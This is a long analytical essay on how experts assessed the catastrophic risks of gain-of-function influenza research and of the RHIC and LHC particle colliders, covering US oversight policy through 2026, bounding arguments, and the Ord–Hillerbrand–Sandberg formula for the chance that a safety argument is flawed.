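Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some gain-of-function research in 2012, according to a 2016 draft by an NSABB working group, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*. They resumed it in January 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government issued new rules the next month. These gave the health department a framework for deciding whether to fund projects that might produce bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals.

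Several safety incidents at US federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 raised doubts about how safely even well-equipped laboratories handled dangerous microbes, although none involved gain-of-function studies. Later that year the government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research while it re-examined the risks and benefits. The government imposed this halt through its power over grants, whereas in 1974 the biologists had halted their own work.

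### Who commissioned whom

The government divided the review among several bodies. It asked NSABB for recommendations and the National Academy of Sciences for two public symposia. NIH hired the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate analysis of the ethics of funding and conducting gain-of-function studies. NSABB also advised on how to design Gryphon's assessment, and NIH used NSABB's May 2015 framework to guide its supervision of the company.

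Gryphon had eight months to complete the study. It presented its work plan to the NSABB working group in June 2015, updated the group regularly, and delivered the results in November. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented them at a public meeting in January 2016.

Gryphon's analysis was a more independent check than the physicists had before Trinity, because the analysts did not depend on the experiments going ahead. But it was not fully independent. NIH, which paid for it, also funded pathogen research, and the board that would use the results had helped design the study and had seen some of the findings early. Such close contact makes an analysis more useful to decision-makers, but it also gives the client several chances to influence the work before the public sees it.

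### What Gryphon calculated

Gryphon divided its study into a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate harm, and an assessment of benefits. The slides from the January meeting, NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), express the risk from accidents as a product of three quantities:

risk = P(infection outside containment) × P(outbreak escapes local control) × consequences of a global outbreak

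P stands for probability. To estimate the first quantity, the analysts used fault trees, similar to the accident trees Weinberg described for reactors. For the second, they used a branching model, in which each infected person infects a varying number of others until the chain dies out or grows beyond control. They estimated the consequences with models that track how people in a population catch a disease and recover from it.

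Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the analysts gave them ranges instead of single values. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo analysis. For the most contagious influenza viruses, they found that only a small minority of laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those would become a global pandemic. Any one accident is therefore unlikely to cause a pandemic by this estimate, but the result does not show how many accidents to expect, and even a small fraction matters when the outcome is a pandemic.

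Deliberate harm is harder to quantify because it depends on what hostile people choose to do. Gryphon partly avoided this problem by calculating how often an attack would have to happen to match the risk from accidents. It found that secretly infecting a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years would be enough. Given how often relevant incidents had occurred, Gryphon suggested that officials give security as much consideration as safety. This break-even figure is useful because people who disagree about the likelihood of an attack can still accept the calculation.

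The analysts also considered whether someone could misuse published results. They counted information as a risk only if it could help someone do harm and had not yet been published. That rule makes sense for deciding whether to publish the next paper, since withholding what everyone can already read achieves little. But each publication reduces the risk that the rule counts, so the analysts could not use it to judge whether the journals had been right to publish the bird flu papers in 2012.

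Gryphon assessed the benefits of gain-of-function research by asking what it could offer science, public health and medicine that other research could not. This was a fairer test than listing everything useful that had come out of the field, because if a safer experiment would give the same vaccine, the vaccine is not a reason to do the dangerous one.

### Why the baseline was an unmodified strain

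Gryphon measured the change in risk when researchers worked with a modified pathogen instead of the unmodified ("wild type") strain. Laboratories already studied unmodified strains, and many of the proposed alternatives to gain-of-function research used them. The comparison therefore matched the choice a funding agency faced.

A relative measure can also be accurate when some of its inputs are poorly known. Suppose the analysts overestimated tenfold how often laboratory workers make a certain mistake. If the overestimate raises the risks from the modified and unmodified strains by the same factor, it cancels when one risk is divided by the other, whereas an absolute estimate would be ten times too high.

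But reviewers cannot decide whether to proceed from the ratio alone, because a small increase in a serious risk may be less tolerable than a hundredfold increase in a negligible one. They also need the absolute risk of working with the unmodified strain, which depends on the unknown accident rates.

Gryphon also compared some modified strains with the one behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, among the deadliest in history, much as Häfele compared reactor emissions with natural radiation. Hearing that a new strain would be no worse may reassure people who accept laboratories holding the 1918 strain, but not those who object to it. That objection later became government policy when the United States stopped funding the re-creation of extinct pathogens in 2026, which would cover rebuilding the 1918 virus, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules.

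### Interviews, gaps and educated guesses

The scientific literature lacked some of the models' inputs, so Gryphon interviewed laboratory workers, laboratory safety professionals and public health practitioners. It asked how particular laboratories contained pathogens, how often they ran certain kinds of experiment, how much material they used and how they would respond to an accident. Gryphon used the answers to help set the input ranges for the Monte Carlo analysis.

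Gryphon interviewed only researchers about how the work was done. It probably had little choice, because only they knew details such as how many experiments a laboratory ran in a year. But this left the analysis depending partly on reports from people with an interest in appearing safe, and Berg, Watson and Singer had noticed forty years earlier that scientists tended to trust their own experiments more than other people's. Running the model thousands of times doesn't remove such a bias, because every run uses the same answers.

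Better records of laboratory safety incidents would have helped experts move closer to an answer on this part of the problem, which in Harvey Brooks's terms was a question they could not answer yet. In 2016 the NSABB working group recommended that the government consider a system to collect and analyse data about such incidents. Four decades after Asilomar, the board was still asking for the table of past cases that an insurer would start with.

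Other gaps were harder to close. In its slides, Gryphon calls it "impossible" to translate results in animals or cells into predictions of how a disease would spread among people. The missing quantity is the reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. It plays roughly the same role in an epidemic as Fermi's k does in a reactor. Biology determines only part of R0, since people change their behaviour during an outbreak in ways that depend on the outbreak. Fermi could measure k on small piles before he built a large one, but nobody could ethically measure how a modified virus spreads among people.

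The analysts handled this by calculating results for a range of R0 values, so they could estimate how much worse a pandemic would be if a strain spread more easily without knowing whether any experiment would produce such a strain. The slides contain only "educated guesses" about whether the strains laboratories had already made were dangerous to people.

They also warn that Gryphon examined one trait at a time, although traits are often linked in real viruses. Changing one may change another, so the combined risk could differ from what the separate results suggest. For seasonal influenza, the analysts left open whether an epidemic that began in a laboratory would add to the year's illness or replace some of it, which affects how many deaths to attribute to the accident.

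### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

Two members of the panel that discussed Gryphon's results in January 2016 had already disagreed in print over how likely a laboratory was to cause a pandemic. One was Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, who led one of the two groups behind the bird flu dispute. The other was Thomas Inglesby, of a health security centre then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, who had argued against Fouchier alongside the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. The two sides' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude.

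Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying the past infection rate among workers in high-containment laboratories by the chance that an infected worker would start a widespread outbreak. Fouchier objected that this rate did not apply to his laboratory because his staff worked under extra precautions. He reduced the probability to account for them and arrived at a very small figure.

Much of this disagreement concerns Knight's problem of how to group cases. If Fouchier's laboratory belongs with high-containment laboratories in general, their accident rate is a reasonable starting point. If its precautions make it too different from them, there are too few comparable cases to calculate a rate, and someone has to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk of an accident.

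Analysts then multiply those estimates. An analyst who sets three factors ten times lower than a colleague does will get a result a thousand times lower, although neither may have chosen a value that looks absurd. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, or that the analyst has allowed for the ways they fail together. One mistake can defeat several safeguards, because a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, take medicine for it or isolate. Weinberg's reactor experts had disagreed about safety rods for a similar reason.

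Experts also disagreed about what the virus would do after it got out. An infected worker could start a pandemic if a modified strain that spreads among laboratory animals also spread among people, but otherwise the accident might end with that worker. Gryphon's analysts later said that animal results could not settle whether such a strain would spread among people, so both sides were relying on judgment about a factor that could completely change the estimate of risk.

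The unit of risk also matters. The risk per worker per year looks far smaller than the risk from all such laboratories over several decades. Both figures can be correct, but a government deciding whether to support a whole field needs the second.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had the better method for a policy covering many laboratories. The historical infection rate they used includes infections caused by mistakes nobody had thought to model, and the incidents of 2014 suggested that formal precautions don't always work as planned. Fouchier was right that an average can misrepresent an unusually careful laboratory. But to show that his risk was lower by many orders of magnitude, he would have needed evidence about how his safeguards performed together, and a few laboratories can't accumulate enough years of work to supply it. His argument is more convincing as a reason to adjust the historical rate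 than as support for a minute probability.

### Safe compared with what?

Even if the experts had agreed on a probability, the government could not have decided what to do from that alone. Safety can only be judged against a reference level, such as the risk of not doing the research or the most risk that a society is willing to accept. Gryphon supplied one kind of reference by comparing modified strains with unmodified ones, but this could not establish how much added risk was worth accepting for a better chance of a vaccine.

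Experts disagreed partly because the harms and benefits differ in kind. The feared harm is an unlikely catastrophe, which would mostly affect people who had no say in the experiment and may live in other countries. The benefit may be an earlier warning or a better treatment, though nobody can know beforehand whether a given experiment will lead to either. Two people could accept every figure in Gryphon's study and still disagree because one gives more weight to rare disasters or to the consent of those at risk.

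In its draft, the NSABB working group called scientific merit a central consideration but said reviewers should also weigh legal, ethical, public health and societal values. It found that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits do not justify their risks. It gave no threshold for identifying those studies, and recommended that reviewers from several disciplines judge proposals case by case.

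Analysis did help narrow the dispute. The working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks large enough to need extra oversight. It defined these as studies that could produce a pathogen that was highly virulent, highly transmissible and likely capable of uncontrollable spread in people. With this definition, critics of a few experiments no longer had to attack the whole field, and its defenders could not answer them by pointing to the many harmless studies.

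Applying the line still required judgment, because a reviewer had to decide before the experiment whether it "could" produce such a pathogen, which is often what the experiment would reveal. The working group recommended an adaptive policy, which officials would adjust as they learned more, and an outside advisory body to make the process open to the public. It also wanted the government to consider covering all American research of concern, whoever paid for it, because the existing rules left gaps.

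### Two rewrites of the rules

In 2017 the government issued new guidance on reviewing research that might create or enhance potential pandemic pathogens, and it ended the funding pause. Agencies could again fund the work after a special review.

The next major revision came in May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change partly to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

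People who usually disagreed were fairly satisfied with the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky research it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful virus research, also welcomed the rules but thought their success would depend on how officials interpreted them.

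The agreement ended because the rules changed. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but several other experts thought the order's wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with much potential benefit.

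The suspension took effect before anyone had written the rules to replace it. By September 2025 the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported, and there were signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new policy, called the delay "very disappointing". 虎嗅网 reports that officials had suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubted that these projects posed the kind of pandemic risk that had started the debate.

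### The 2026 ban and its exceptions

The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet that definition, research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might meet the definition can still receive funding once an independent review body has confirmed that it does not fall under the ban.

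The definitions in the new US policy still leave room for subjective judgment, although according to ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy replaces several "complex and subjective" policies with one clear standard. Research counts as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". It does not count if they would think the outcome possible but highly unlikely. The policy sets no numerical threshold between the two, so Lipsitch and Fouchier could apply the same definition to the same experiment and disagree about whether it counts.

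The policy is also unclear about whether benefits can justify research it bans. Its opening section says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh a possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. If a large enough benefit can take an experiment out of the banned category, the ban depends partly on another risk-benefit judgment.

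Researchers make the first assessment themselves. Before applying for federal money, they must state in writing whether their project meets either definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution prepare a risk-benefit analysis. The committee must have at least five expert members, none with a conflict of interest, and institutions are encouraged to add people from the local community. The national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. Each year it can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless.

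Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. This gives them a strong reason to take the assessment seriously. It may also lead them to avoid harmless projects that might count as dangerous, since guessing wrong would hurt them much more than choosing another topic.

The review body is broader than any group that examined the earlier hazards. Its members are to include specialists in biosafety, ethics, medicine, public health and law enforcement as well as microbiology, and it must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations. An agency makes the final funding decision, much as the Atomic Energy Commission made the final decision after hearing from Teller's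 reactor committee.

Private research remains mostly outside the ban. Institutions that take federal life-science money must look for such work in their laboratories and report it, whoever funds it, but those that take none are only encouraged to follow similar rules. An interagency group will consider further measures, although according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern.

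Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. An ASM officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who had spent years asking for tighter controls, said that officials might apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

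In 2024, Lipsitch and Gronvall both supported a policy despite their different views of the research. Their complaints in 2026 suggest that unclear rules can divide experts from the government even when they agree that some oversight is necessary. With a clearer rule, scientists would have known how much risk the government had chosen to accept, though the rule would not have settled how much it should accept.

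The default is now to stop, whereas before Trinity it was to go ahead. Under the 2026 policy, suspended projects cannot resume until the agencies have issued their own instructions and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, gave 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to issue the instructions, so both should have been in place by mid-November. Another passage in the policy allows agencies 180 days, until January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to keep checking for guidance. By then, some of those projects had been idle for more than a year.

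## How much is a safety argument worth if the argument may be wrong?

Gryphon's analysts could not learn from nature how a modified virus would spread among people. The physicists who assessed particle colliders did have evidence from nature, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck planets and stars for billions of years. A collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light, and people asked whether a collision in either of two such machines could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collides protons and lead nuclei.

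Every official review found the colliders safe. The most careful critics asked how far anyone should trust a written argument when an error could kill everyone. They did not claim that a disaster was likely.

### Three feared disasters

A particle collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. It might trigger vacuum decay, a shift of empty space to a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which could convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter.

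The strangelet scare began with an attempt to reassure people. In 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether RHIC might make black holes. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he also called strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". The press took up the story even though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers.

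Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dismissed black holes with a bounding argument. They found that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest possible space, gravity would still be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole.

For vacuum decay, the committee used a natural analogue, updating a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. After allowing for gold being much rarer than iron among cosmic rays, the committee put the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

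Strangelets were harder to dismiss because physicists know the theory of quarks but can't reliably calculate what it implies for strange matter. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. (A positive lump would attract electrons and be as harmless as an ordinary nucleus.) The committee considered each of these conditions unlikely and thought the theoretical case against a disaster was sufficient by itself, but it also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory.

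### The Moon and the problem of speed

The Moon has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its surface, so iron nuclei among the cosmic rays hit other iron nuclei there. The committee estimates that this has happened about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, mostly at energies below RHIC's. If RHIC were going to make a single dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should already have made about 10¹⁷ of them.

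*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) points out a weakness in this argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet made in a collision could be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet made there would probably hit other nuclei and break up before it could stop and start growing. The Moon's survival might therefore be no evidence that slow strangelets are harmless.

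Most theorists expected that any strangelets would form mainly among the fast fragments of a collision, in which case the lunar argument would hold. Dar and colleagues wanted a limit that did not depend on this expectation, so they considered the occasional nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest within a few million years and end up in the gas that forms new stars. It would then consume its star and release at least as much energy as a supernova. Since astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance of making a slow strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per gold collision. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, and Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

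That reply had a gap too. A strangelet that decays when left alone in space would vanish long before any star formed, but it might still last the tiny fraction of a second needed to stop in the material around RHIC and start growing there. The committee added this possibility to a revised version of its review and thanked two outsiders for correspondence about it: Wagner, whose letter had started the controversy, and Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge. Busza and colleagues considered the scenario highly contrived but conceded that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

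### Black holes at the LHC

Meanwhile, the theory behind the reassurance about black holes changed. The RHIC committee had called quantum-gravity effects strong enough to produce a black hole "a pipe dream" for foreseeable accelerators. But in some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances, and by 2001 physicists were discussing how they might study black holes made in a collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's original reasons for ruling them out. His conclusion about RHIC may still have been right, but the episode shows that a confident theoretical premise can quickly lose support.

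CERN's management commissioned a safety report in 2003, which found no danger, and later asked five physicists to update it. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), begins with a count of cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Across the visible universe, cosmic-ray collisions have been equivalent to about 10³¹ such programmes.

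The reviewers admitted that the problem of speed applied here too. They answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

They first argued that a microscopic black hole would decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation, and nearly all physicists accept this, though nobody has observed it directly. The same result follows from a more general argument that, under quantum mechanics, anything colliding quarks can make should be able to turn back into similar particles.

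Suppose this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, since quarks are charged, and physicists understand well how matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7,000 times the mass of a proton, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless or impossible to make this way.

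That left black holes that were stable and neutral, which could pass straight through the Earth and the Sun. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that such black holes existed and asked what other effects they would have. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are so dense that they would stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from within.

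How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to do noticeable damage. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays should long ago have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. Together the two ranges cover every possible distance, so no dangerous value is left.

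When Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the assumption least favourable to safety, such as the fastest plausible growth of a black hole in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They also used neutron stars as a check, but this check could fail if the most energetic cosmic rays were mainly heavy nuclei and the neutrinos expected alongside them were missing or behaved unusually.

For strangelets, the LHC reviewers could use results from RHIC, which had been running for several years. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for a fragile strangelet to form easily. Ellis and colleagues compared forming one to making an ice cube in a furnace, and expected it to be even less likely at the LHC. They also noted that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would test the furnace model. This staged approach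 was sensible, but it could not have helped reviewers decide whether to start RHIC, because those results did not yet exist.

### Who wrote the reviews

The reviewers were all physicists, and most had ties to the laboratories or their funders. Wilczek had helped to raise the worry he was assessing. He and the other three Brookhaven committee members worked at universities and a research institute, but all four had research grants from the US Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz belonged to CERN's theory division, though Dar also worked at an Israeli university. CERN was then building the LHC, which would collide lead nuclei in an experiment called ALICE. To their credit, the three reported that their safety margin for ALICE was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, and advised further study.

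Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety review were in CERN's theory division. One of the four was Michelangelo Mangano, whose paper with Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, supplied the review's argument about dense stars. In that paper, Mangano and Giddings thank the other four reviewers for their help. The two documents are therefore closer to one piece of work than to two separate checks.

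This does not make the physics wrong, and few people outside the field could have done the calculations. The reviewers also published their reasoning in detail, which the physicists before Trinity could not do, and this let outsiders find faults in it. Still, complete independence from CERN was hard to find. Even Kent, the most persistent critic, thanked CERN for financial support.

### Kent's expected deaths

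In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) and a longer paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), Kent objected to the claim that the evidence from the Moon and stars was enough without the theoretical arguments against strangelets. He did not challenge the theoretical arguments themselves.

The published limits are upper bounds on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. To judge whether a bound is reassuring by itself, Kent proposed asking whether people would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths. The table applies his method to the main bounds for ten years of running RHIC.

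| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron collisions at lower energies are a fair comparison | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 0.1 |
| Stars: slow strangelets would cause supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: only collisions involving gold count, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: only collisions at RHIC's energy count | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
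| Moon: only gold at RHIC's energy counts | no useful bound | no useful bound |

Kent thought it obvious that no government would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Under ordinary principles of risk aversion, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths if the expected number of deaths is also 120. A bound on the risk that allows 120 expected deaths is therefore too weak to settle whether RHIC should run.

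He compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of serious harm to a small group of people below about one in a million. The equivalent limit for killing everyone alive would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

Multiplying the bound by the world's population is a reasonable test of whether the bound is strong enough to rely on alone. Alvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that the multiplication was "absurd". It would indeed be a poor way to forecast deaths, since the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

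Kent also found plain mistakes. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that some lunar limits left "a comfortable margin of error", though one of them allowed about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The claim about 500 million safe years was wrong too, because a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would allow a high probability of disaster over that period.

After Kent's criticism, the committee removed its reassuring remarks and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

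Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. This is what Häfele called embedding. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one on other people. He accepted that the benefits of an experiment might justify some risk, but said its supporters should make that case openly instead of calling the risk negligible. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits beforehand, and people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

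Kent was right that the astronomical bounds could not justify RHIC by themselves, and the committee's revision largely conceded this. The case for starting the collider then depended on theory. The committee found the theory compelling but gave no figure for how likely it was to be wrong.

### The formula for argument failure

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned this problem into an equation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that matters to a decision-maker is

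P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers find it convincing and give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. They also think that disaster would be very unlikely even then, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The formula gives

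P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report, not a one-in-a-billion stroke of bad luck.

With these inputs, lowering the report's figure barely changes the total. Mangano once spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example would lower the total by only about a tenth of a per cent. Even a figure of zero, meaning the disaster is impossible, would remove only the first term.

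One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The model may omit something important, as happened with lithium-7 at Castle Bravo. Or someone may miscalculate. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. That is more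 than a million times the yearly risk the argument was meant to establish.

RHIC's safety case turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. In a universe where planet-destroying disasters were common, the few remaining observers would see much the same history as we do.

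The three Oxford researchers also applied the formula to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the formula's second term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They supposed, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the last word on the collider's safety.

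### What the formula leaves out

The best way to reduce the second term is to add another argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. Ord and his co-authors praised Giddings and Mangano's paper because a reader who doubts that black holes decay can still rely on its evidence from dense stars.

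A second safety argument helps more the more independent it is of the first. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets overlap, because working out what a strangelet would do to the Moon requires theory. If the theory is badly wrong, both arguments could fail.

For black holes, however, the connection between arguments makes a disaster less likely. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without decaying. Physicists expect both processes to follow from very similar quantum principles. If those principles are wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge too, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped many like it. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not decay, though they could not strictly exclude one.

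A more basic limitation is that the formula does not supply P(X|not A). The example's figure of one in a thousand is an illustration, and Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know the right value for the LHC. In Knight's terms, any such value is an estimate, because there is no set of similar cases to base it on. Someone who sets it at one in a billion can accept the formula and still conclude that the LHC is safe.

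There are reasons to assign a low probability to disaster even if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to fall, and a collider disaster would still need several unlikely things to be true. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, their new upper limit on the risk was 10⁻¹² a year, which was stricter than the earlier one. The probability also depends on what counts as a flaw. Counting every slip makes flaws common but mostly harmless, while counting only mistakes that destroy the argument makes them more dangerous but rarer than general error rates suggest. Anyone who uses retraction rates to estimate the chance of a flaw has to use the same definition when estimating the chance of disaster given a flaw.

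The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a number to act on. A figure of one in a billion can't be taken at face value unless somebody also defends a very small value for the second term. The LHC reviewers gave good physical reasons for expecting that term to be small, but they did not estimate it. Both colliders have since run without disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this can't show how large the risk was, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

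Some readers worried that the formula would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody knows of a way it could, and that refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for pencils but less well for colliders, because people had described specific ways a collider could cause a disaster, and one option was to leave the machine off.

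*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, Pascal's mugging, in which someone can block any action by claiming that it carries a tiny chance of enormous harm. It replies that the objection has little relevance to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Allowing for a flawed argument also matters less for AI. Ord and his co-authors note that when a risk estimate is already 10 per cent, allowing for a flaw might change it only to 10.001 per cent.

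## When did experts advise against going ahead, and were they heeded?

The Trinity test, the Chicago pile, the recombinant DNA experiments and the colliders all went ahead without the disasters that people had feared. This does not show that the experts who approved the work judged well, because luck could also have produced these outcomes. Someone who took five gambles, each with a one in ten chance of disaster, would avoid disaster in all five about 59 per cent of the time.

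The famous cases are also a biased sample. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the worst failures would have left nobody to study them. Experiments that somebody stopped are easy to overlook because they produce no results and few stories. That leaves mostly cases in which the experts advised going ahead and nothing terrible followed, and these alone cannot show whether the experts judged well or were lucky.

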